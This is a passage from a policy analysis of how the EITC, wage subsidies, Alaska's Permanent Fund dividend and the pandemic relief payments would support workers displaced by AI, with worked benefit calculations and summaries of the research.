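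The EITC's popularity has limits that matter for displaced workers. When its costs rose after 1993, Republicans attacked the credit as an invitation to fraud, citing a 1994 IRS sample in which 29% of electronic claims were too large. Congress tightened the rules and barred people who made false claims from receiving the credit for up to ten years. Political support is also mainly for helping working parents. Representative Dave Camp told the House in 1995 that the "whole purpose" of the credit was to help families with young children stay off welfare, and that childless workers should not get it. Congress kept the credit for childless workers, but except in 2021 it has raised the amount only in line with prices.

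### What the credit pays after a layoff

As earnings rise from zero, the credit grows by a fixed share of each dollar (the phase-in), then stays at its maximum (the plateau). Above a second threshold, it falls by a smaller share of each further dollar until it reaches zero (the phase-out). The table gives the 2026 rules for an unmarried taxpayer, from the IRS's *Earned income* and ustax.tools' *2026 EITC amounts and income limits*. For married couples, the phase-out starts and ends about $7,270 higher.

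| Children | Phase-in rate | Earnings needed for the maximum | Maximum credit | Phase-out starts | Phase-out rate | Credit ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.65% | $8,680 | $664 | $10,860 | 7.65% | $19,540 |
| One | 34% | $13,020 | $4,427 | $23,890 | 15.98% | $51,593 |
| Two | 40% | $18,290 | $7,316 | $23,890 | 21.06% | $58,629 |
| Three or more | 45% | $18,290 | $8,231 | $23,890 | 21.06% | $62,974 |

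Unemployment insurance (UI) benefits are not earned income, so they don't help anyone qualify for the credit. But they count toward total income, and the credit phases out based on earnings or total income, whichever is larger. A laid-off worker can therefore lose some of the credit by collecting UI.

Suppose the Texas worker from the earlier examples, who earned $52,000 a year, is a single parent of two. In an ordinary year the credit is $1,396. The employer lays the worker off at the end of June. After 13 weeks on UI at $520 a week, the worker starts a job that pays $36,000 a year.

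- **Earnings for the year.** $26,000 from the old job and $9,000 from the new one, or $35,000.
- **Total income.** Adding $6,760 of UI brings it to $41,760, which is the larger figure, so the IRS uses it.
- **Credit.** Income is $17,870 above the start of the phase-out. At 21.06% that takes $3,763 off the maximum of $7,316 and leaves $3,553.

The credit is $2,157 higher than before the layoff, but the worker lost $17,000 in wages. It would have been another $1,424 higher if unemployment insurance didn't count as income. By law, the IRS holds refunds that include the credit until mid-February, more than seven months after this layoff. Until 2010, workers could ask their employer to pay part of the credit with each paycheck, but only about 3% of those eligible did, and Congress ended the option.

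The credit helps more in the years that follow. The same parent, now earning $36,000 a year, gets $4,766, which is $3,370 more than before the layoff. The increase covers about a fifth of the $16,000 drop in pay for as long as the children qualify, normally until they turn 19, or 24 if they are full-time students. TAA's wage insurance would have replaced half the drop, but only up to a total of $10,000. The increase in the credit adds up to more than that by the third year. Unlike the wage insurance, the credit is also available to a 35-year-old parent whose job loss had nothing to do with trade.

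If the parent had found no work for a whole calendar year, the family would have lost the usual $1,396 credit as well as the salary.

A programmer without children does much worse. One who earned $104,000 in Texas, lost the job in December 2025 and had no earnings in 2026 would receive $15,730 in UI over 26 weeks and no credit. Earning $8,000 from a short contract in the fall of 2026 would by itself bring a credit of $612, but the UI would raise total income to $23,730, which is over the limit. Based on the 2027 amounts that ustax.tools lists, a full-time job at the federal minimum wage that year would bring a credit of about $390, and any job paying more than $20,164 would bring none. A 23-year-old programmer would be too young to claim the credit.

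The credit helps couples with two earners more, because when one loses a job the other is usually still working. If the Texas worker's spouse earns $30,000, the couple's income is normally too high for the credit, but they get $4,713 in a year when the Texas worker has no job and collects $13,520 of UI. Marianne Bitler, Hilary Hoynes and Elira Kuka found the same pattern nationally in *Do In-Work Tax Credits Serve as a Safety Net?* (2017). When unemployment rose, more married couples with children received the credit, and they received more. Among single parents, the largest group of recipients, there was no clear change.

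Congress has once made the credit respond to unemployment nationwide. A law passed in December 2020 let people use their 2019 earnings to calculate their 2020 credit if that gave them more, and Congress allowed this again for 2021. Congress had earlier done the same for victims of some hurricanes. Under the 2026 amounts, a parent of two whose earnings fell from $20,000 to $4,000 would get $1,600 without such a rule and $7,316 with it, provided their total income stayed under $23,890. The rule would do little for the parent on $52,000, whose credit was small to begin with, and nothing for the programmer. It protects low-paid parents for a year, and no one has to establish why the job ended.

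### Whether the credit brings people into work

*EITC and Child Tax Credit Promote Work, Reduce Poverty*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, quotes Hilary Hoynes as writing that the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) may come to be seen as "one of the most successful labor market innovations in U.S. history". The praise rests largely on evidence that the credit draws single mothers into jobs, though economists no longer agree on that evidence. City Journal used the same evidence to argue for work-based support over a basic income.

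The best-known early study, published by Nada Eissa and Jeffrey Liebman in 1996, compared single mothers, who gained from the 1986 expansion, with single women without children, who could not claim the credit. The share of single mothers in the labor force rose from about 73% to 75% between the mid-1980s and the end of the decade, while the other group's share stayed at about 95%. After adjusting for differences between the women, Eissa and Liebman estimated that the expansion raised single mothers' participation by up to 2.8 percentage points. They found no sign that women who already had jobs cut their hours. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that the childless women's share, already 95%, had almost no room to rise in a good economy.

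In a 2015 working paper, Hoynes and Ankur Patel applied a similar method to the much larger 1993 expansion. They estimated that each additional $1,000 of credit raised employment among single mothers without a college degree by 7.3 percentage points and cut the share of their families in poverty by 9.4 points.

Kleven (2024), *The EITC and the Extensive Margin*, challenges the earlier research on how the credit affects whether people work at all (the extensive margin). It examines every federal expansion and state versions of the credit through about 500 event studies, which track employment year by year before and after a change in the rules. The estimates were spread evenly around zero. Only the 1993 expansion came with a large rise in single mothers' employment, which Kleven attributes to welfare reform and falling unemployment. States began imposing work requirements and time limits on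 welfare in 1992, and the 1996 law extended them nationwide. Unemployment fell from 6.9% in 1993 to 4% in 2000. Both changes affected single mothers more than single women without children, so the usual comparison between these groups counts the effects of both changes as effects of the credit.

Comparing mothers of two with mothers of one partly separates the credit's effect from that of welfare reform, because both groups went through the reform but the 1993 law gave mothers of two a far larger credit. The comparison is imperfect because cash welfare also paid larger families more, so losing it pushed them harder to find work.

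In *Employment Effects of the Earned Income Tax Credit*, a reply to an earlier version of Kleven's paper, Schanzenbach and Strain (2021) also studied all the federal expansions since 1975. They found that expansions did raise employment, and the results held up under different methods. Jacob Bastian likewise estimated in 2020 that the original 1975 credit raised mothers' employment by 6%. The two sides can disagree about the same history because three of the five main expansions (1975, 1991 and 2009) took effect during or just after a recession. Estimates of the credit's effect therefore depend on how single mothers' employment would have fared in those recessions without it, which nobody can observe.

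Kleven's result is probably the safer guide to the effect of a modest expansion today. The older estimates rely heavily on the 1990s, when several things changed at once. Kleven cites an elasticity of 0.25 as the earlier consensus, meaning that employment rises by 2.5% when the gain from working rises by 10%, and that now looks high. But he has not shown that the effect is zero, and an average near zero could hide a real response to a large, well-publicized increase.

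Randomized trials can separate the effect of a credit from other events that happen at the same time. Paycheck Plus, a trial run by the research organization MDRC, offered low-income single adults without dependent children a bonus of up to $2,000 a year for three years, several times the normal credit. It raised employment by about two percentage points in New York but had no clear effect in Atlanta. A Canadian trial in the 1990s, the Self-Sufficiency Project, offered much more money to single parents who had spent at least a year on welfare, provided they found full-time work within a year. The supplement roughly doubled full-time employment, from about 14% to 29%, but the difference disappeared after payments stopped. Large supplements can therefore bring people into work when jobs are available, but small ones have little effect.

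Almost none of this evidence comes from displaced workers. Someone who has just lost a job of ten years rarely needs persuading that work pays. The credit matters to that person mainly as a supplement to the lower wage of a new job. The evidence on that effect is less contested, because all sides of the dispute accept that the credit raises the incomes of parents with low-paid jobs.

### Wage subsidies if AI lowers pay

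A wage subsidy is a government payment that raises what a worker takes home or lowers what an employer pays. The EITC is one kind. The economist Edmund Phelps proposed another in his 1997 book *Rewarding Work*, in which the government would pay employers to hire low-wage workers. Oren Cass, a conservative policy writer, proposed adding the money directly to paychecks in *The Once and Future Worker* (2018). His subsidy would cover half the gap between a worker's hourly wage and a target of $15, so someone earning $9 an hour would take home $12.

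The case for subsidies is strongest if AI lowers what employers will pay for a job without removing the job. Suppose software could do a bookkeeper's work for the equivalent of $16 an hour, and the bookkeeper won't work for less than $20. Without help, the job disappears. With a subsidy of $4 an hour, the bookkeeper stays employed and keeps the experience and contacts that come with a job. The public pays a fifth of the wage, and the bookkeeper's work covers the rest.

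The subsidy needed to preserve a job grows quickly as the software gets cheaper. In an invented example, if the software costs the equivalent of $5 an hour, the subsidy must be $15, or three-quarters of a $20 wage. The government is then paying people to do work that employers no longer need them to do, and it would do better to pay for different work, as Casar and Sperling propose, or simply give people the money.

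It also matters who receives the subsidy. A credit paid to workers makes them willing to accept lower wages, but this helps an employer only if the wage can fall. Where the minimum wage or a pay scale prevents that, only a payment to the employer makes hiring cheaper. The EITC would therefore do little to slow the replacement of workers who already earn close to the minimum.

If wages can fall, employers gain some of the money spent on the credit. *Is the EITC as Good as an NIT?* (Rothstein, 2010) simulates this effect and compares the credit with a negative income tax of the kind Nixon proposed. In Rothstein's preferred version, each dollar spent on the credit raised workers' after-tax incomes by 73 cents, because more people looked for work and pay dropped. Pay also dropped for workers who couldn't claim the credit. A dollar of negative income tax raised incomes by $1.39, because some people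 worked less and employers had to pay more to fill jobs. These simulations assume the credit brings many people into work. If Kleven is right that it brings in few, it has little effect on wages, and almost all of the money stays with the families who receive it. The credit can't increase employment much without also pushing down some wages.

Existing subsidies work best when displaced workers find new jobs at lower pay, but even then they would miss many people, because they depend on how low a wage is and ignore how far it has dropped. A programmer whose pay falls from $104,000 to $60,000 still earns too much for the EITC or Cass's plan. Wage insurance, which is based on the size of the loss, would suit this person better if Congress raised its income limit. The EITC already works reasonably well for a warehouse worker with two children whose pay falls from $40,000 to $32,000. The credit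 grows by $1,685 a year, and the worker only has to file a tax return to get it.

The phase-out also reduces what that worker gains from a raise. Between $23,890 and $58,629 of earnings, a single parent of two loses 21 cents of credit for each extra dollar earned and almost 8 cents more to payroll tax, so nearly 30% of any raise is gone before income tax. Eissa and Hoynes estimated in 2004 that expansions of the credit had lowered employment among married mothers by about one percentage point, because a second wage often reduces the credit a couple gets for the first. A larger credit for displaced workers would need either a steeper phase-out, which would take more of each raise, or a longer one, which would cost more and reach families in which no one has lost a job.

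None of these designs helps if AI removes jobs faster than new ones appear. A parent with no earnings gets nothing from a 40% phase-in rate and would get nothing from an 80% rate. To reach people without work, Congress would have to drop the earnings requirement that Long put at the center of the credit in 1972. It dropped the earnings requirement for the child tax credit in 2021 and restored it a year later.

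## Whether a dividend from public wealth lasts and how much it can pay

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend, an equal payment funded by public wealth, every year since 1982. Unlike the Earned Income Tax Credit, it doesn't depend on having a job. The state presents it as residents' share of its oil wealth. It is the main American precedent for plans to give everyone a stake in AI, and it has proved hard to abolish but much easier to shrink.

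### How oil money became a yearly check

Oil companies found a huge field on state land at Prudhoe Bay in 1967. Alaska's budget was $124 million in 1969, and in fiscal year 1981 the state collected $3.7 billion from oil. Legislators had quickly spent an early windfall of nearly $900 million, which worried many residents.

Governor Jay Hammond proposed putting part of Alaska's mineral revenue where the legislature could not spend it. That required a constitutional amendment, because Alaska's founders had regarded earmarked revenue as "a fiscal evil" that took spending decisions away from elected officials. In 1976 voters created the Alaska Permanent Fund, a public wealth fund that receives at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and similar income. The state can invest the principal but cannot spend it unless voters amend the constitution again. The legislature decides how to use the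 investment income.

Hammond argued for the fund as a way to save for later generations and curb wasteful spending. Legislators could pay out its income as a dividend, reinvest it or spend it on government. Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer (2023), in *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes*, write that Hammond came to want a dividend because he thought the fund would last longer if the public had a stake in it, a form of policy feedback.

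His first version, passed in 1980, promised each adult $50 for every year lived in Alaska since statehood in 1959, so a newcomer would receive $50 and someone who had been there throughout would receive $1,050. State lawyers argued that equal shares would tempt residents to demand risky investments and quick payouts before population growth reduced their shares.

Ron and Patricia Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), seven of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices found that the plan violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and an eighth rejected it on other grounds. Payments for the previous 21 years could not encourage people to stay, though higher payments for future years might. The Court held that rewarding residents for past contributions was not a legitimate purpose for a state, and warned that the same reasoning would let states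 ration university places or public jobs by length of residence. One Alaska legislator had already pointed out that newcomers helped build the pipeline that made the dividend possible.

The state then paid everyone the same amount. The first checks, for $1,000 each, went out in 1982 and totaled $450 million, about 6% of all personal income in Alaska. Anyone who has lived in the state for a full calendar year can apply, whatever their income or work. Children get a full share, but people who spent the previous year in prison for a felony get nothing.

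### The formula and how it gave way

The 1982 law, which has not been repealed, sets the amount by formula. The fund's managers take 21% of its total net income over the last five fiscal years. Half of that goes into a separate account, which the state divides equally among eligible applicants. If the fund earned $20 billion over five years (an invented figure), 21% would be $4.2 billion, half of that would be $2.1 billion, and 600,000 people would get $3,500 each.

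Basing the payments on a five-year total smooths them, and the fund's investments are spread around the world, so the amount has little to do with how Alaska's economy is doing. Alaskans grew attached to the money, and in a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed spending part of the fund's earnings on state government.

Oil prices collapsed after 2014, and Alaska, which has no personal income tax or general sales tax, ran a deficit of billions of dollars. In 2016 the legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends, as the formula required. Governor Bill Walker vetoed nearly half of it, and each resident got $1,022 instead of the roughly $2,000 the formula would have paid.

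Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, sued with two former legislators. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's 2016 veto* (2017), they argued that the 1976 amendment let the legislature commit the fund's income to dividends permanently, so the money should move automatically, without a yearly appropriation that a governor could veto. The state supreme court unanimously disagreed. Justice Winfree (2017), in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, wrote that the amendment had earmarked the money going into the fund but left the money coming out under the ordinary rules. Without another amendment, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs." The legislature had voted on the money every year since 1982, apparently to avoid this dispute, and for 34 years the vote had been a formality.

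A second change came in 2018, when the legislature began using the fund to pay for government. A new law allowed the state to withdraw a fixed percentage of the fund's five-year average value each year, at first 5.25% and later 5%. Economists often assume that a fund can sustain a draw of about that size indefinitely. The law did not specify how to split the draw between dividends and public services, and it left the old dividend formula in place. Legislators have bargained over the size of the dividend every year since.

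| Year | Payment per person | How officials arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | Flat amount |
| 1984 | $331 | Formula; the smallest payment so far |
| 2008 | $3,269 | Formula, plus a $1,200 energy rebate |
| 2015 | $2,072 | Formula; the last year before the veto |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Formula amount, roughly halved by veto |
| 2020 | $992 | Legislative bargain |
| 2022 | $3,284 | Legislative bargain after oil prices jumped; includes $662 in energy relief |
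| 2024 | $1,702 | Legislative bargain; includes $298 in energy relief |
| 2025 | $1,000 | Legislative bargain |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Legislative bargain; includes $200 in energy relief |

The 2026 payment went to nearly 600,000 people, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). Inflation makes the decline steeper than the table suggests. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026), a paper on statistical methods that uses Alaska as its example, puts the 1984 dividend, the smallest of the 1980s, at about $1,040 in 2026 dollars. That is slightly more than the 2026 dividend without the energy payment. The first checks, also for $1,000, were worth more than three times as much as the 2026 dividend.

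### What the dividend competes with

The fund itself has grown from an initial deposit of $734,000 in 1977 to $91.9 billion in mid-2026. In the year to June it sent the state $3.8 billion, about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators are free to allocate, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026).

For the following budget year, the draw from Alaska's Permanent Fund is $4.0 billion, which covers both public services and the dividend (Alaska News' *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year* (2026)). Nearly 600,000 payments of $1,000 come to about $600 million, or 15% of the draw. Including the energy relief, the share is 18%. In 2018, when the state first used the percentage draw, dividends were about $1.0 billion of the $2.7 billion drawn, or 38%. Before then, legislators had spent almost none of the fund's earnings on general government.

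Schools and the University of Alaska compete most visibly with the dividend for state money. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to pay the full dividend set by the formula. In 2019 he tried to fund it by cutting state support for the university by $130 million, about 40%. After protests and a campaign to recall him, he settled for a cut of $70 million over three years, and that year's dividend was $1,606, about half the formula amount. Stone (2026) reports in *Gov. Dunleavy vetoes $89.5M from Alaska budget but leaves school funding intact* that in June 2026 he left in place hundreds of millions of dollars for running, repairing and building schools.

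Legislators have an obvious reason to keep the dividend low, since every extra $100 per person costs about $60 million. The formula would have paid roughly $3,800 in 2025. Following it would have cost about $1.7 billion more than paying the $1,000 that legislators chose, and that difference is more than Alaska spends on its public schools in a year.

Alaska could pay for services with a tax instead of cutting the dividend, and the choice matters a good deal for poorer families. Everyone receives the same dividend, so everyone loses the same amount when the state cuts it. In 2025, a family of four received about $11,200 less than the formula would have paid. That is 22% of income for a family on $50,000 and less than 5% for one on $250,000. *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* (Keithley, 2026) makes this case against cutting the dividend to fund government.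 Keithley advocates larger dividends, but the arithmetic holds for any flat payment. An income tax raising the same sum could take much less from the poorer family, but Alaska repealed its income tax in 1980, as it was creating the dividend, and has not brought it back.

Hammond was therefore half right about feedback. Voters have kept the principal intact for fifty years, and no governor has proposed ending the dividend outright, but the dividend's supporters have not managed to protect its size. Politicians who wanted the money could leave the principal alone because the constitution let them spend the earnings. The principal is not fully protected either, since the constitution does not require the state to top it up for inflation. For two years running, the state has moved none of the fund's earnings into the principal, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion*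 (2026).

The dividend has shrunk because legislators vote each year to pay less than its formula requires, not because of policy drift. The formula would have kept up with the fund's growth if they had followed it. They can pay less because one legislature's formula doesn't bind the next, and a national dividend that Congress created by ordinary law would have the same weakness.

### Whether people work less

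Many Americans worry that people would stop working if the government sent everyone money. Alaska's dividend is an obvious test, but nearly every resident gets it, so there is no comparison group of Alaskans without it.

Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, got around this by comparing Alaska from 1982 to 2014 with a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other states. (Marinescu is the economist who proposes a Digital Dividend for AI.) They chose the weights so that the average matched Alaska's employment rate, age structure, schooling and industries between 1977 and 1981. For employment, the states were Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota.

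Employment in Alaska was 0.1 percentage points higher than in the synthetic version, effectively no difference. The share of people working part-time was 1.8 points higher, an increase of 17%, mostly among married women. Jones and Marinescu suggest two effects offset each other. People with more money may choose to work a little less, but they also spend it locally, which creates jobs in shops and restaurants. From studies of lottery winners, Jones and Marinescu calculate that the first effect alone should have lowered employment by about 1.7 points, and they expect the spending to have added back about 1.0.

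The estimate is less reassuring than it sounds, because the margin of error runs from a 3.0-point fall to a 3.3-point rise. That rules out a mass withdrawal from work but not the 1.7-point fall. Bibler and his coauthors add that the years around 1982 were unusual. The completion of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline five years earlier had a large effect on the labor market, and the repeal of the income tax raised take-home pay just before the first check arrived. Any lasting effect of either would show up in the comparison as an effect of the dividend.

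Bibler and colleagues instead compared work in the months before and after the payment, which usually arrives in early October, in years with large and small dividends from 1994 to 2017. When the dividend was $1,000 larger, women with jobs worked about 1.25 fewer hours a week in the following months. Men became 1.7 percentage points more likely to have a job, probably because people were spending the money. For men and women combined, the amount of work fell by 0.8% over the year. An earlier study by Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn found that both men and women worked less when dividends were larger, but it relied largely on differences in family size, which may affect work for other reasons.

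The most recent estimate again shows no clear drop in employment. Pala (2025), in *Control VAR*, points out that the largest dividends followed stock market booms and arrived just before the recessions of 2001 and 2008, so a study of Alaska alone would attribute the recessions' job losses to the dividend. Pala therefore subtracts the changes in states that pay no dividend, where employment fell at the same times. With that adjustment, a dividend $1,000 larger has no clear effect on the employment rate over two years, while jobs in leisure and hospitality rise by about 1.7%. The share of people working or looking for work falls by a quarter of a percentage point, though that result weakens when the method changes.

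These studies all find that a payment of one or two thousand dollars a year has little effect on employment and may slightly reduce hours. That is only weak evidence for either side about a payment large enough to live on. The trial that Sam Altman helped fund tested a payment closer to that size. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that low-income adults who got $1,000 a month for three years worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than a comparison group and were about two percentage points less likely to be in the labor force. But the trial paid only 1,000 people, too few for their spending to create local jobs.

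### Where the money goes

Using records from a personal finance website, Lorenz Kueng estimated in 2018 that Alaskan households spent about 25 cents of each dividend dollar on everyday goods and services within three months, and that richer households reacted most strongly. An earlier study by Chang-Tai Hsieh found hardly any increase in spending, perhaps because people knew the money was coming and planned for it. A study of police reports in Anchorage, published in 2020, found that substance-abuse incidents rose by about 10% in the four weeks after payment and property crime fell by 8%. Some of these effects come from paying a year's money at once, and monthly payments would probably reduce them.

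The dividend's effect on poverty is larger, because the same sum matters more to someone with little income. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska Anchorage estimated in 2016 that it kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans above the poverty line each year, after correcting official figures that leave out income children receive. Among Indigenous people in rural Alaska, where paid work is scarce, Berman found that dividends lowered the 2000 poverty rate from about 28% to 22%. That effect has since faded. *What do we know about the effects of the Alaska PFD?* (Guettabi, 2019) links this to the growth of other dividends, paid by the regional corporations that Alaska Natives own. The estimates also predate the payments of the 2020s, most of which have been smaller after inflation.

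### What a national dividend would cost

Advocates of a basic income often suggest $1,000 a month. Paying that to the roughly 260 million adults in the United States would cost about $3.1 trillion a year. A fund that paid out 5% of its value each year would need to hold about $62 trillion to cover that cost. That is roughly what all publicly traded American companies were worth in mid-2025, and about thirty times the size of Norway's fund, the largest in the world.

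Alaska's $91.9 billion fund comes to about $124,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents. A national fund as large per person would hold around $42 trillion. Even Alaska could not pay each recipient $1,000 a month from its fund. If the state spent all of this year's $4.0 billion draw on dividends, leaving none for schools, roads and everything else, each recipient would get about $6,700, or $556 a month.

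The table shows how much each American adult would receive from funds of different sizes at a 5% draw. The last column assumes that politicians keep the same share for other purposes as Alaska does now, leaving 18% for residents.

| Size of fund | Yearly draw | Per adult if residents get all of it | Per adult at Alaska's 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $50 billion | $192 a year | $35 a year |
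| $10 trillion | $500 billion | $1,923 a year | $346 a year |
| $62.4 trillion | $3.12 trillion | $12,000 a year | $2,160 a year |

At Alaska's share, a dividend of $1,000 a month would need a fund of almost $350 trillion.

A fund also takes a long time to build. Alaska's took five decades to reach its present size, with a quarter or more of the state's royalties going in each year and some large extra deposits, including $900 million in fiscal year 1981. Alaska had an unusually easy task because it already owned the oil and had few residents. The federal government owns no comparable share of the AI industry, so it would first have to tax the companies, buy their stock or persuade them to donate shares. If Congress started a fund after a wave of layoffs, it would have little money to pay the people who had lost their jobs.

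Alaska's dividend was not designed to replace wages, and residents treat it as a yearly bonus. An Anchorage financial adviser quoted in *How to make the most of this year's $1,200 Permanent Fund check* (White, 2026) suggests spending a third, saving a third and splurging with the rest. For the Texas worker in the earlier examples, who earned $52,000 and could draw $520 a week in unemployment insurance, $1,200 would equal a little over two weeks of benefits. The worker would receive the dividend with or without a job, so it would make the household slightly richer every year but replace none of the lost pay.

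The timing would also be a matter of luck. Someone laid off in Alaska in November waits eleven months for the next payment, and the amount follows the stock market with a long delay. The formula dividend reached $2,069 in 2008, as the financial crisis struck, and had fallen to $878 by 2012, when national unemployment was still around 8%.

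## Whether emergency payments arrive in time and what remains afterwards

Alaska pays its dividend on the same schedule regardless of how many residents have recently lost their jobs. In 2020 and 2021 the federal government sent out far larger sums in response to job losses. The first money arrived within weeks, and nearly all of these payments had stopped by the end of 2021.

### What Congress passed

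Employers cut 22 million jobs in two months in the spring of 2020 (Edelberg, Furman and Geithner 2022, *Lessons Learned from the Breadth of Economic Policies during the Pandemic*). Congress responded with six laws in about a year. The main ones were the CARES Act of March 2020, a second relief package that December and the American Rescue Plan of March 2021. Dynan and Elmendorf (2025), in *Lessons for Automatic Fiscal Stabilizers from the Great Recession*, put the total cost at about $5.1 trillion, four times the cost of the stimulus laws that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Much of the money went to businesses, hospitals and state governments. The table lists the payments to individuals.

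| Measure | What it paid | Who could get it | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | $1,200, then $600, then $1,400 per adult, plus money for children | Most households below an income limit | One-off payments; the last round began in March 2021 |
| Weekly supplement | $600, later $300 | Anyone drawing unemployment benefits | $600 in July 2020; $300 in September 2021 |
| Pandemic Unemployment Assistance | Weekly benefits, at first for up to 39 weeks and later 75 | Self-employed people and others outside unemployment insurance (UI) whom the pandemic kept from working | September 2021 |
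| Extra weeks of UI | At first 13 weeks, later 49 | People who had used up their state benefits | September 2021 |
| Monthly child tax credit | $300 per child under six, $250 per older child | Most families with children | December 2021 |

Neither the checks nor the 2021 child credit required earnings. A single parent with no income and children aged four and eight could get $8,200 from the three rounds of checks. The child credit added $6,600, half in monthly payments and half at tax time. In an ordinary year, the same parent would have received nothing from the child credit or the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC).

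People who lost their jobs could get much more. Someone who was out of work throughout could collect $600 a week for 17 weeks and $300 a week for 36 weeks, a total of $21,000 on top of regular benefits.

### Why the supplement was a flat sum

State benefits normally replace about half of a typical worker's pay, and lawmakers wanted to replace all of it. Many states couldn't top up each person's benefit to their old wage because they ran UI on aging mainframe computers that couldn't calculate a different supplement for each worker, according to Reuters' *Aging tech means raises for some Americans who lose jobs* (2020). In the Senate, 47 Republicans voted to cap benefits at a person's previous earnings. States said they would need six to eight months to set that up, according to the Senate Republican Policy Committee's *Helping Unemployed Americans* (2020). Congress chose a $600 supplement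 for everyone, roughly the gap between the average benefit and the average wage.

The average wage was a poor guide to what unemployed people had earned, because most of those who lost their jobs in the pandemic were low-paid. *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic* (Ganong, Noel and Vavra, 2020) estimated that people unemployed in 2019 had previously earned an average of $1,010 a week, compared with $886 for those unemployed in the spring and summer of 2020. The median for the 2020 group was $630. As a result, 76% of eligible workers could receive more in benefits than they had earned at work, and the median replacement rate was 145%.

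Nevada's rules show how this happened. The state paid 52% of a worker's previous wage, up to $469 a week. The table gives total weekly benefits, with the replacement rate in brackets.

| Old weekly wage | Regular benefit | With the $600 supplement | With the $300 supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $208 (52%) | $808 (202%) | $508 (127%) |
| $630 | $328 (52%) | $928 (147%) | $628 (100%) |
| $1,000 | $469 (47%) | $1,069 (107%) | $769 (77%) |
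| $2,000 | $469 (23%) | $1,069 (53%) | $769 (38%) |

While the $600 lasted, any Nevadan who had earned less than $1,069 a week received more on benefits than at work. Nationally, the median laid-off janitor could collect 167% of their old wage, while janitors who kept working got no automatic raise. The worker in the last row, who had earned $104,000 a year like the programmer in the earlier examples, lost almost half of that pay even with the $600.

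### How quickly the money came

The first checks went out about two weeks after the CARES Act became law, according to The Hamilton Project. Similar payments took about six weeks in 2001 and three months in 2008, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) already had most people's incomes, and often their bank details, from their tax returns. It also got faster with practice, taking almost four months to pay 90% of the money in the first round and less than three weeks in the second, according to Brookings' *Economic Impact Payments* (2021).

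The people who missed out were often those who needed the money most. One in 20 eligible people had not received the first check after six months. Many had incomes too low to require a tax return, so the IRS had no record of where to send the money. *Stimulus Checks* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, also lists people without bank accounts, homeless people and families of mixed immigration status among those who missed out. In 2020 the IRS contacted about 9 million people who might have been eligible. In May 2021 Treasury inspectors identified 10 million who might still be owed money, but the IRS had no plans to contact them.

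State unemployment offices had a much harder job, because the number of people claiming benefits rose from 2 million in February 2020 to 30 million in May while the offices were also setting up Pandemic Unemployment Assistance. Over the following year, 48 of the 53 state and territorial agencies failed to pay regular claims on time. At least 6.2 million people waited a month or more for pandemic benefits, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2022). The state offices eventually paid the overdue benefits, but that didn't help people whose rent was due while they waited.

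### Speed and fraud

State agencies normally ask a former employer to confirm why a job ended. Congress and the Labor Department relaxed these checks to speed up payments, and self-employed people had no employer to ask. Until the end of 2020, applicants for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance could certify their own eligibility without proof of past work. Criminals applied under stolen identities, sometimes in several states at once.

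GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraud accounted for $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15%, of unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic. The Labor Department thought this estimate was probably too high. The Inspector General's audit found that four states had paid 42.4% of the money improperly in the first six months. The auditors chose those states partly because they looked risky, and they examined only 214 cases, so the figure can't be applied to the whole country.

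"Improper" also covers much more than fraud. The Labor Department later put the improper payment rate for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance at 35.9%. Officials knew that 17.0% of payments were too high, but they couldn't confirm whether another 17.4% were valid, according to the AEI, a conservative think tank. A house cleaner who really had lost all her clients but had no paperwork would fall into the second group. By March 2023 states had identified $55.8 billion in overpayments and recovered $6.8 billion.

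The error rate for the checks was only about 2%. The IRS needed to know a family's size and income, whereas a UI office also has to know why someone stopped working, what they used to earn and whether they are looking for a job. A program for workers displaced by AI would also have to establish the cause of the layoff, and would probably be even slower in an emergency. But checks with few conditions also go to millions of people who have lost nothing.

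### What the money did

The UI backlogs let economists measure how benefits affect spending. *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* (Ganong, Greig and colleagues, 2022) used JPMorgan Chase bank records to compare people whose paychecks had all stopped at the end of March 2020. Some received their first benefits in April and others not until June, and the two groups had spent about the same before. Those paid promptly spent 42 cents of each dollar within a month. Unemployed households normally cut their spending, but while the $600 weekly supplement lasted they spent more than before they lost their jobs.

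The supplements affected job-finding much less than spending. Ganong and colleagues studied the starts and ends of the supplements, and compared workers whose benefits rose by a large percentage with workers whose benefits rose by a small one. A 10% increase in benefits lengthened unemployment by about 1% under the $600 supplement and by 1% to 2% under the $300 one. They estimate that the supplements explain only 5% of the shortfall in employment during the pandemic, but more than 20% of the recovery in spending.

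About half of what kept this effect small could apply to future recessions. People have little reason to turn down a job for a payment that will soon end, and searching harder helps less when few employers are hiring. The rest was specific to the pandemic, when many employers called their old workers back. Most workers displaced by AI can't expect to be called back, and a supplement that lasted for years would give them more reason to put off taking a new job. The study also leaves out people without steady work or a Chase account.

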